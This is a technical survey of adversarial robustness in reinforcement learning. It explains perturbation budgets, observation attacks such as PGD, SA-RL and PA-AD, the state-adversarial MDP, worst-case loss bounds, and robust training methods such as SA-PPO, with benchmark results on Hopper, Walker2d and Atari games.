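# Adversarial robustness in reinforcement learning across different perturbation budgets

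## What is a perturbation budget, and how is an agent attacked within it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Most current agents use a neural network to turn an observation (such as a screen image or a list of joint angles) into an action, and a change to the input that a person would never notice can produce a very different output. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an agent keeps performing when an attacker makes such changes on purpose. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation. Most methods for training robust agents need a value of ε before training starts, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within it.

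### Agents, rewards and values

The usual model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then gives a reward, a single number, and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that appears throughout this literature, the state consists of 11 positions and velocities, the action sets the motors, and the reward is for moving forward without falling over.

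An agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that it takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ normally lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Agents learn to maximise this discounted sum, but papers mostly report the undiscounted total over an episode (one run, from the start to a fall or a time limit). The scores below are undiscounted totals.

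The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect if it follows its policy from state s. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best possible policy could act perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in every state. Q-learning estimates that function from experience. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) sets out a version in which each observed step moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

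Four learning algorithms come up repeatedly. DQN (deep Q-network) stores the Q-function in a neural network, which suits tasks with a short list of actions, such as Atari games. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly and clips its objective to discourage large changes in any one update. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network that outputs an exact continuous action and a second network, the critic, that estimates Q. SAC (soft actor-critic) also pairs a policy with a critic, and adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's actions. A "vanilla" agent is trained without any robustness method.

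### A ball around the true state

The attacks covered here change only what the agent observes. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the agent a different state ŝ. The agent chooses its action from ŝ, but the reward and next state still depend on s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) named this setting the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They give the example of a car with a faulty GPS reading. The error doesn't change where the car is, but a route planned from the wrong position can end at a wall.

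The perturbation set B(s) contains every observation that the attacker may show when the true state is s. In experiments it is nearly always a ball:

B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε}

The bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so ε = 0.1 lets the attacker move every coordinate by up to 0.1 at the same time. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the summed squares. A value of ε means little unless the norm is given, because the gap between the two norms can grow with the number of coordinates. Moving all 11 of Hopper's coordinates by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞ and about 0.33 in ℓ2. Moving every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by 0.1 is still 0.1 in ℓ∞ but 8.4 in ℓ2. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for robustness tests, uses ℓ∞ for agents with discrete actions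 and ℓ2 for agents with continuous ones. Most other work uses ℓ∞ for both.

Using a single ε for all coordinates also assumes that they have comparable units, but raw robot states mix angles with speeds. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues apply the norm to normalised states on the robot tasks. For their DDPG agents, they divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, measured on an unattacked baseline agent, so ε = 0.075 means 7.5% of a standard deviation in every coordinate. Some papers don't follow this convention. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies ε to the raw coordinates, before any normalisation inside the agent, and sets separate budgets for each environment. The same ε can therefore describe quite different attacks in the two schemes.

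On Atari games, the usual budget is ε = 1/255 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is one brightness level in an 8-bit image. For the simulated robots, the common values are 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d, a two-legged walker, though the 2020 paper goes up to 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm. Later papers have mostly kept these figures. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) explicitly adopts them to keep its scores comparable with earlier ones.

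ε is nearly always a limit per step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, define it as the adversary's budget "for every step". A Hopper episode can last 1,000 steps, and the attacker may use the full ε on each of them, because nothing runs out. A budget for the whole episode would be a different kind of limit, for instance on how many steps the attacker may touch. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, describes earlier "strategically timed" attacks of this sort, which perturb only selected frames and still degrade behaviour over the long run. The per-step limit is the one that robust training methods normally build in.

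Some attacks target the agent's actions or its environment instead of its observations. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) gives the example of a driving agent that picks a steering angle, which an attacker shifts before it reaches the wheels. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adversaries that push on the agent or change the environment's physical parameters. In these cases the world itself changes, and the agent can observe the change. Robustness to such changes is therefore a separate property from robustness to false observations, and a budget for one does not convert into a budget for the other.

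The symbol ε can refer to three different budgets. Venkatesh and colleagues distinguish the attacker the designer imagines during training, whose ε is the training budget, from the actual attacker at test time, whose ε is the attack budget. Some agents also make a protective calculation while they run, and the ε in that calculation is the defence budget. For example, one agent in that paper considers the true states that could lie within ε of its observation and takes the action with the highest worst-case Q-value over those states. The three budgets can differ. An agent could train at 0.05, run with a defence set for 0.075 and meet an attacker with 0.1, in which case the true state may lie outside the set that the defence searches. The main results of the 2020 SA-MDP paper use equal training and attack budgets, which allows clean comparisons between methods but shows little about the effect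 of a mismatch.

### How the attacker picks a perturbation

The oldest attacks follow gradients. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) traces them to a 2017 demonstration on Atari games with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇L)

The loss L rises as the agent's preferred action becomes less likely, and its gradient ∇L shows which direction to change each coordinate of the observation to increase L. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient because an ℓ∞ budget lets each coordinate change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change.

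Suppose a single artificial neuron computes z = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5. For the observation s = (0.2, 0.3), z = 0.6. An attacker who wants a larger z follows the signs of the gradient (2, −1), raising s₁ and lowering s₂. With ε = 0.1, this changes the observation to (0.3, 0.2) and raises z to 0.9. No permitted observation gives a larger z, because the function is linear.

Because a neural network is not linear, one long gradient step can easily miss the most damaging perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and keeps the result inside the ε-ball. Zhang and colleagues attacked vanilla DQN agents with ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255. In Pong, the average score fell from 21 to −21, the best and worst possible scores.

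With continuous actions, it is less obvious what the attacker should maximise. One option is to use the agent's own critic to find an observation ŝ that leads the agent to take an action with a low Q-value in the true state s. This works only as well as the critic does, and PPO does not learn a Q-function at all. For PPO, the 2020 paper instead tries searching for an observation with a low V(ŝ). This is the wrong objective, because V(ŝ) is the value of being in ŝ, and the robot is still in s.

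The same paper introduces two attacks that avoid the agent's critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the agent's action most. It measures the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. PPO's continuous policies are typically Gaussian with a mean μ and a covariance Σ, and if Σ does not depend on the state, the attack amounts to maximising

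(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

At ŝ = s, this quantity and its gradient are both zero, so the search adds random noise to move away from that point. MAD takes little compute and needs no value function, but a very different action is not necessarily a very harmful one.

The Robust Sarsa attack targets the agent's reward more directly. The attacker freezes the policy, watches it run, and fits a new Q-function to the resulting data. A penalty during fitting discourages the Q-function from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because a jagged Q-function gives misleading gradients. The attacker then uses the Q-function's gradient to find an observation that leads the policy to take a low-valued action. The penalty can make the attack much stronger. A vanilla PPO agent on Walker2d averaged a reward of 2,225 under the attack without the penalty and 914 with it.

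All of these methods choose each perturbation separately. Sun and colleagues call such attackers myopic, since they spoil the current action when it might pay better to let it pass and steer the agent towards a trap. (Robust Sarsa does look ahead through its Q-function, but only to a future in which the attacks have stopped.) An attacker that plans is possible because, once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker's own problem is an ordinary MDP. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned this into an attack that others call SA-RL. It runs as follows:

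1. The attacker's network reads the true state s and proposes a change Δ.
2. The algorithm clips s + Δ so that it lies in B(s), and shows the agent the result.
3. The agent acts, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state.
4. The attacker receives −r as its own reward, and PPO updates its network on batches of such steps.

SA-RL only needs to run against the agent many times, without access to its weights or gradients. Solving the attacker's MDP exactly would give the strongest possible attack within B(s). A neural network trained for a limited time only approximates that solution, which is why the 2021 paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks.

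SA-RL works poorly on images because its attacker has to output an entire perturbed picture. PA-AD, the attack that Sun and colleagues propose, uses a "director" trained by reinforcement learning to choose only the direction in which to push the agent's policy. When the agent picks from a list of actions, the director names a target action, one of at most 18 on Atari. An "actor" then searches the ball for the observation that pushes the agent furthest in that direction, which requires access to the agent's network. Against a DQN agent in Pong at ε = 0.0002, PA-AD lowered the score from 21 to −21. With the same number of training steps, SA-RL lowered it only to 20, and random noise had no effect. The result shows that a good attack can succeed within a very small budget, but this budget is about a twentieth of one brightness level, so the attack works only if the agent accepts fractional pixel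 values.

### What weak attacks hide

A policy's nominal return is the total reward it earns when nobody is attacking it. Its worst-case return is what it earns against the strongest attacker within the budget. Experimenters can measure the nominal return by running the agent, but they can only estimate the worst-case return, because they can only test the attackers they have thought of. Vanilla PPO on Hopper, at ε = 0.075, shows how far off that estimate can be. The first column of scores comes from the 2020 SA-MDP paper, and the second from the two 2021 papers that introduced SA-RL and PA-AD.

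| Attack | Average score, 2020 | Average score, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,168 | 3,167 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 2,101 |
| Critic-based | 1,799 | 1,464 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,505 | 1,410 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 794 |
| Robust Sarsa combined with MAD | 734 | not reported |
| SA-RL | not reported | 636 |
| PA-AD | not reported | 160 |

Somebody who tested this agent in 2020 with random noise alone would have concluded that it kept 92% of its score. The strongest attack in the same paper left it with 23%, and PA-AD, a year later, with about 5%. The budget was 0.075 throughout. (The near-identical unattacked scores suggest that all three papers used the same saved agent. The gap between the two random-noise figures looks too wide for chance over 50 episodes each, so something else probably differed, perhaps the way the noise was drawn.)

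Running several weak attacks does not fix this. The vanilla PPO agent for Walker2d in the 2020 paper scored 4,620 unattacked, 4,589 under the critic-based attack, 4,480 under random noise and 4,469 under MAD. These three attacks made the agent look almost perfectly robust, but Robust Sarsa reduced its score to 914. Different attacks can also make an agent fail in different ways. On Ant, a four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues found that Robust Sarsa made the agent stop moving, for a small positive score, while SA-RL made it walk backwards, for a score of −872.

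The newest attack is not reliably the strongest. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SA-RL cut a vanilla agent's score to −660, while the newer PA-AD cut it to −356. All of the learned attacks are also sensitive to their training settings, so Andam and colleagues train 2,328 separate attackers for every agent they report (1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust Sarsa). This takes about 1,382 hours of processor time per agent. The older Robust Sarsa still produced the lowest score for several of their robustly trained agents. The lowest score from any such search is an upper estimate of the worst-case return, because a better attacker could lower it further.

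### Bounding the network's output

Bound propagation instead computes limits that no attack within the budget can exceed. For the neuron above, z = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5 at s = (0.2, 0.3) with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the first coordinate lies in [0.1, 0.3] and the second in [0.2, 0.4]. The smallest z comes from the smallest s₁ and the largest s₂, which gives 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.3. The largest z comes from the opposite corner and is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9. So z stays in [0.3, 0.9] whatever the attacker does. The upper limit equals the value that FGSM reached, so no other attack within this budget can raise z further.

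In a deep network, the computed bounds are usually wider than the true range of outputs. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes an interval through each layer without tracking how the neurons depend on one another. Suppose two neurons both copy s₁, which lies in [0.1, 0.3], and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always zero, but the method treats the two intervals as independent and returns [−0.2, 0.2]. This error builds up from layer to layer, so the guarantee still holds but is more pessimistic than it needs to be. Tighter methods track some of the dependence but need more computation. Zhang and colleagues note that the most expensive can be orders of magnitude slower than running the network, and for training they use an intermediate method that takes a few times as long as a plain run.

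The budget only sets the width of the first intervals in this calculation. For the neuron, doubling ε to 0.2 widens the range of z to [0, 1.2]. Computing this new range takes one more pass through the same arithmetic with the same weights.

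## What does the state-adversarial model guarantee about performance under attack?

Bound propagation computes limits on what a network can output under attack, but the designer of an agent usually cares about reward. A slightly wrong action might have no effect on reward, or it might tip a robot over and end the episode. Zhang and colleagues used the SA-MDP to study how much an attacker can reduce a given policy's reward, and whether there is a best policy for an agent under attack.

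### The worst attacker for a fixed policy

In the notation of the SA-MDP, an attacker is a function ν that picks an observation ν(s) from B(s), and the agent draws its action from π(a|ν(s)). For a fixed policy π, let V(s) be its value without an attacker and Ṽ(s) its value under the attacker that makes it as low as possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that Ṽ satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

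where p(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The false observation ŝ appears only in the action probabilities.

The equation also gives a way to compute Ṽ. The procedure starts from any guess, such as Ṽ = 0 everywhere. For each state, it tries every observation in B(s) and keeps the lowest result as the new Ṽ(s). Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so repeated sweeps converge to the correct Ṽ. At γ = 0.99, it takes at most 459 sweeps to cut the error to 1% of its initial size.

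The budget enters this calculation only through B(s). A larger ε adds observations to the set, and the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so the worst-case return of a fixed policy falls or stays the same as ε grows. Computing the new worst-case return requires no learning, but it does require a complete list of states and exact transition probabilities, which nobody has for a task like Hopper. For such tasks, experimenters have to train attackers such as SA-RL and accept an upper estimate of the worst-case return.

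Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's rule is deterministic, depends only on the current state and never changes. These restrictions do not weaken the attacker if the agent's policy is fixed and has no memory, because the attacker's problem is then an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that satisfies all three restrictions.

The model places fewer limits on what the attacker knows. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual worst case, in which the attacker has a clean copy of the environment and knows the agent's policy, the details of every defence, and the true state in real time. Real attackers will often know less, so Ṽ is a lower bound on the agent's expected return. The bound holds only for attackers who stay within B(s) and do not alter the environment itself.

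### A three-state example

A toy environment from the 2020 paper shows how much an attacker can affect performance. It has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. Action 1 stays in the current state, and action 2 moves from S1 to S2, S2 to S3, or S3 to S1. The agent earns 1 for leaving S1 and 1 for each step it stays in S2 or S3. Every other transition earns 0. With γ = 0.99, earning 1 on every step gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

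The table gives the value of four policies from S1, S2 and S3, in that order. In the last column, the attacker may show the agent any of the three states at any time.

| Policy | No attacker | Worst attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move on in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Flip a coin on every step | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

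The policy in the first row is the best one without an attacker, but it loses all its value under attack. When the agent is in S1, the attacker shows it S2, so it stays. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the attacker shows it S1, so it moves on. The other three policies ignore the observation, so the attacker cannot affect them.

The best policy therefore depends on the budget. The original example doesn't define distances between states, but suppose that S1, S2 and S3 lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. For ε below 1, the attacker cannot change what the agent sees, and the first policy has a value of 100 from every state. At ε = 1, the attacker can show the agent a neighbouring state instead of the true one, and the same policy has a value of 0 from S1, 99 from S2 and 100 from S3. In S2, the attacker shows S1 once and the agent moves to S3, where it stays whatever it sees. At ε = 2, the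 policy has a value of 0 from every state.

An agent can also follow a policy in between, taking the right action for the state it observes with probability ½ + x. Its value is 100(½ + x) without an attack and 100(½ − x) against an attacker who can show any state. At x = 0.1, these values are 60 and 40. Within this family of policies, raising the value under attack by one point lowers the unattacked value by one point, and the right choice of x depends on how likely an attack is.

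An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any random one, but that is not true here. Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, so the attacker can always find an observation that leads to the wrong action, and these policies are worth 0 from every state. The other two are "always stay" and "always move on", and neither is worth at least 50 from all three states, whereas the coin flip is worth 50 from each.

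Random policies don't fully solve the problem either. To be best in every state, a policy would need a value of 100 from S2 and S3, to match "always stay", and at least 50 from S1, to match the coin flip. To earn 100 from S2 and S3 against an attacker who can make it observe any state, the agent must stay whatever it observes. But then it also stays in S1, where it earns nothing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an SA-MDP need not have an optimal policy in the usual sense, and that a designer may have to accept a lower value in one state to get a higher value in another.

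### Agents that remember

The 2020 paper suggested policies with memory as one possible solution. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, use the same three states to prove that memory does not guarantee a policy that is best in every state. To earn anything from S1 when nobody is attacking, the agent must at some point move on after seeing only S1 and staying every time. An attacker can create the same history in S3 by showing S1 on every step. The agent may then eventually leave S3 and miss a reward, which puts its value there below 100.

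This proof assumes that the agent remembers its observations and actions but does not see its rewards while it runs. If it saw them, it could tell S1 from S3 by staying for one step, because staying gives a reward of 0 in S1 and 1 in S3.

The difficulty comes from requiring one policy to be best from every starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that for finite problems with a known distribution of starting states, some policy with memory achieves the highest possible worst-case return. For example, if every episode starts in S1, the agent can move on once and then stay forever. This plan ignores all observations, so it is worth 100 against any attacker.

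Their solver gave a similar result on Freeway, an Atari road-crossing game, over 12 decisions. From the standard start, a fixed sequence of moves was already optimal, so false observations could do no harm. They therefore started the game at random in one of two similar-looking positions and gave the attacker a budget large enough to make the agent confuse the two (500 in ℓ2, or about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly). The game was worth 0.857 to the agent without an attacker. With an attacker, it was worth about 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered about 59% of the loss. Exact solutions are practical only for short games, because every two extra steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30 in randomly generated tests.

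### When the ordinary best policy is also robust

In the three-state example, the attacker harms the agent by making it confuse states that call for different actions. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), which introduced the CAR-DQN training method, assumes that no permitted perturbation changes which action is best. Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy takes the right action whatever the attacker shows it, so it earns the same return with or without an attack, and no other policy can earn more. A deterministic optimal robust policy therefore exists, and it achieves robustness without sacrificing nominal return.

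*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces this assumption with a restriction on the attacker. In each state s, the attacker can show only those observations in B(s) that have the same best action as s. In the three-state example, the attacker could still swap S2 and S3 but could no longer swap either with S1, and the ordinary best policy would keep its value of 100.

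How much this restriction leaves out depends on ε. Li and colleagues prove that the attacker can change the best action only in states within ε of certain boundary points, where two actions tie for best or the optimal Q-function jumps. For example, if an agent on a line from 0 to 1 should go left below 0.5 and right above it, the states within ε of 0.5 make up 10% of the line at ε = 0.05 and 40% at ε = 0.2. A policy could satisfy the condition almost everywhere at its training budget but fail it over a large region at a higher one.

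The paper argues that exceptional states are negligible in complex tasks, with a volume of order ε^d when the state has d dimensions. This seems too optimistic. The estimate would hold if the boundary points were isolated, but where the best action switches across a surface, the affected strip has a volume proportional to ε, which is far larger than ε^d when ε is small. Volume also does not measure how often the agent visits the strip. For example, a controller that balances a pole by pushing left or right works near the switching point most of the time.

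The theory also covers only finite action sets. With continuous actions, the best action usually changes slightly whenever the state does, so almost no false observation would have the same best action as the true state.

The condition is most plausible for images. In a driving simulator, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that PGD noise at ε = 15/255 was easy to see but left the pedestrians in place, so the right action was still to brake. Their own attack drops the norm limit and uses an image generator to erase the pedestrians. Driving on is then the right response to the altered image, so even a perfect policy would fail. The condition is less plausible for robot states, because a slightly altered list of angles and speeds usually describes another real state of the robot.

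DQN agents are easy to fool, even though they are trained to approximate the ordinary optimal policy, which is often robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way training measures error. A network can match the optimal Q-function closely on average and still be wrong in many tiny regions of the state space. They construct a task in which these regions occupy almost none of the state space but lie within ε of nearly every state. The agent plays almost perfectly when nobody attacks it, but an attacker can mislead it almost anywhere. If the network's largest error is small, however, the vulnerable region in that task shrinks to a strip about 2ε wide.

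### A limit on the loss

Even when no best policy exists, it is possible to limit how much any particular policy can lose. The limit uses the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Theorem 5 of the 2020 paper states that

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ C · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

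with C = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|. (The paper calls this constant α.) Here max|R| is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring. In words, if no permitted observation changes the agent's action probabilities by much, no attacker within the budget can reduce its value by much.

The proof begins by merging the agent and its attacker into a single policy, π′(a|s) = π(a|ν(s)), which acts in the ordinary MDP. The question is then how far apart the values of π and π′ can be. Zhang and colleagues answer it with a 2017 theorem on constrained policy optimisation, but a shorter argument leads to nearly the same constant:

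1. Let d be the largest distance in the theorem. Run π and π′ side by side from the same state, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. At each step they then pick different actions with probability at most d.
2. Until the first disagreement, both runs earn the same rewards.
3. If they first disagree at step t, every later reward can differ by up to 2 max|R|, which adds up to at most γᵗ · 2 max|R|/(1 − γ).
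4. Multiplying by d and summing over all t gives a loss of at most 2 max|R| · d/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how many chances the agent has to make a mistake, and the other reflects how long a single mistake can keep reducing reward.

At γ = 0.99, this argument gives a constant of 20,000 max|R|, while the published C is 19,802 max|R|. Andam and colleagues found that the published value is too small because the 2020 proof leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. Their corrected constant, 2 max|R|/(1 − γ)², matches the larger value.

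The difference is only 1%, but the published inequality can fail. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it stands and −1 per step from the moment it falls, and it cannot get up. It never falls without an attacker, but an attacker can raise its chance of falling to d per step. At γ = 0.99, the loss in expected discounted return is 20,000d/(1 + 99d). For d = 0.00001, the loss is 0.1998, slightly above the published bound of 0.1980.

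C does not depend on the policy or on ε, so the budget affects the bound only through B(s). For a fixed policy, a designer can therefore find the bound at a new ε by computing the largest distance over the new set, for example with bound propagation, and multiplying it by C. If the network has a known Lipschitz constant, that constant can bound the distance at every ε.

Taking the maximum over all states is harder because, with continuous states, a designer can usually check only a sample, which gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. The newer bounds from Andam and colleagues use an average over the states that the unattacked policy visits, which is much easier to estimate from ordinary runs.

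### How informative the limit is

The constant is so large that the bound is useful only for very small distances. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so a bound above that figure is uninformative. The table shows when this happens with the published constant.

| γ | Largest possible loss | C | Distance at which the bound stops being informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
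| 0.9 | 10 | 182 | 0.055 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,802 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,998,002 | 0.0005 |

For a policy that draws its action from a Gaussian, the distance reaches 0.005 when the mean shifts by only about 1.25% of the standard deviation. A PPO agent would therefore have to be almost completely insensitive to the attack for the theorem to give any guarantee at γ = 0.99.

The three-state example shows how loose the bound can be. For the policies that take the right action with probability ½ + x, the largest distance is 2x and the loss is 200x. The true loss is therefore 100 times the distance, while the bound is 19,802 times it. Each mistake in this environment loses only one reward, because the next state is as valuable as any other. The falling robot, by contrast, never recovers from its mistake, and its loss comes very close to the corrected bound when d is small. A much smaller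 constant would therefore need extra assumptions about the task, such as a limit on how long a mistake can affect rewards.

For a greedy DQN agent, the distance is 0 if the false observation leaves the agent's action unchanged and 1 if it does not. At a distance of 1, the bound is about 198 times the largest possible loss. A distance of 1 is also hard to avoid when states vary continuously. If the policy uses more than one action, some states lie right beside a boundary between actions, and even a tiny ε can push the observation across. The bound is then the same at every ε above zero, so it cannot show whether a larger budget makes the agent more vulnerable. If the distance is 0 in every state, the attacker cannot change any action, so no theorem is needed to show that the agent loses nothing.

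Zhang and colleagues used bound propagation to check whether any perturbation within ε = 1/255 could change the actions of their robustly trained Atari agents. It ruled out a change for every action one agent took in Pong, but for only 47.5% of actions in RoadRunner. The RoadRunner agent still averaged 44,678 points under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 44,638 without one. This attack did no measurable harm, but a stronger one might, and Theorem 5 gives no useful limit on how much performance the agent could lose.

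The theorem also limits only the loss of value under attack, so a policy with a small loss can still perform badly. An agent that always stays has a distance of 0 at every budget, and the bound correctly puts its loss at 0, but from S1 it earns nothing with or without an attacker. Minimising the distance alone would favour such policies, so the training methods derived from Theorem 5 add the distance as a penalty to the ordinary objective of earning reward.

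## How does robust training build a budget into a policy?

In a robust training method, the training budget ε usually appears in only one or two lines of the algorithm. The finished policy is an ordinary network that takes an observation and returns an action, and ε affects it only through the weights.

### Penalising changes of action

The first methods built on the SA-MDP add a penalty to an agent's usual training loss. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues designed one each for PPO, DDPG and DQN. For PPO, the penalty is

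R = Σₛ max over ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ εₜ of KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ))

where εₜ is the budget at training iteration t. The sum runs over the states in the latest batch of experience. The optimiser adds κR to the PPO loss, and the weight κ sets how much robustness counts against reward. The resulting method is called SA-PPO.

The penalty differs from the bound in Theorem 5 in two ways. It sums over visited states, because taking a maximum over all states is infeasible, and it replaces the total variation distance with the KL divergence, which is easier to compute. A small KL divergence still guarantees a small total variation distance, because the distance is never more than √(KL/2). For a Gaussian whose mean shifts by half a standard deviation, the distance is 0.197 and this limit is 0.25.

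When the policy is Gaussian with a fixed covariance, the penalty for each state is half the quantity the MAD attack maximises. SA-PPO therefore searches for the observation that changes the action most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that change.

The inner maximisation can use either Langevin search or bound propagation. Langevin search starts at the true state and takes ten noisy gradient steps of size εₜ/10, moving the result back inside the ball after any step that leaves it. The search may miss the worst observation, so the penalty can be small even though a damaging perturbation exists. Bound propagation computes an upper limit on the maximum, which training then reduces. The true maximum cannot exceed this limit, but if the limit is loose, training also penalises the agent for changes that no attacker could cause.

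DDPG needs a different penalty because it outputs one exact action. The total variation distance is 1 as soon as that action changes at all, which gives the optimiser no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues imagine adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the action. If a false observation moves the action by a small distance d, the total variation distance is then about 0.4d/σ. (The paper has 0.8d/σ because its proof omits the factor of one half in the definition, but κ absorbs the difference.) This leads to

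R = Σₛ max over ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ εₜ of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂

For DQN, the aim is to keep the highest-valued action the same. If a* is the agent's choice in the true state and c is a small positive constant, the penalty is

R = Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The bracket is positive if some permitted observation makes another action look better than a*. The penalty stops falling once a* leads by at least c throughout the ball B(s). The budget sets the size of B(s). The published pseudocode for SA-DQN also contains an εₜ, but that is the probability of trying a random action, a standard part of DQN. PGD replaces Langevin search for this penalty.

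### Raising ε gradually

All three methods start with a budget of zero, probably because a strong penalty on an untrained network would favour a policy that ignores its observations.

| Method | Steps without the penalty | Steps raising ε | Steps at the full ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA-PPO (Hopper, Walker2d) | none | 1.5 million | 0.5 million |
| SA-DDPG | 1 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
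| SA-DQN | 1.5 million | 4 million | 0.5 million |

An SA-DQN agent trains at the budget it is supposed to withstand for only the last twelfth of its training. Before that, it passes briefly through every smaller budget.

### Early results, and the failure of plain adversarial training

An alternative is to attack the agent during training in the hope that it adapts. Zhang and colleagues tried this as a baseline, using a critic-based attack on either half or all of the training steps. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average return without an attack, and the second is the lowest average return under any of five attacks. The budget is 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid, a simulated human figure with 376 state dimensions.

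| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO, half the steps attacked | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| PPO, every step attacked | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| SA-PPO, Langevin search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, bound propagation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

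On Humanoid, SA-PPO raised the lowest return under attack from 884 to 6,074 and also improved the return without an attack. The unprotected PPO agent was a fair baseline because Zhang and colleagues had searched for better settings after the published ones gave a return of only about 2,000.

The adversarially trained agents did almost as badly without an attack as with one, so they had mostly failed to learn the task. The attack used in training may be partly responsible, because it looked for observations with a low V(ŝ), which is the wrong objective for this setting. This failure was avoidable, since the Hopper agent scored 2,755 without an attack when Zhang and colleagues repeated critic-based adversarial training in 2021. But the training still gave no protection on Hopper, where the agent's lowest score under attack was 291, compared with 636 for ordinary PPO.

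The SA penalties also helped the other two algorithms. For DDPG on Ant at ε = 0.2, the lowest return rose from 142 to 2,007 with Langevin search and to 1,820 with bound propagation. For DQN at ε = 1/255, the score under ten-step PGD rose from −21 to 21 in Pong and from 56 to 1,232 in BankHeist. In Freeway, it rose from 0 to 30, but the unattacked score fell from 34 to 30.

The better method for solving the inner maximisation differed between the PPO tasks and the Atari games. Langevin search gave a higher worst result than bound propagation on all three PPO tasks. On Atari, bound propagation did at least as well as PGD in every game, with the largest gap in RoadRunner, where it scored 44,732 under attack and PGD scored 20,402.

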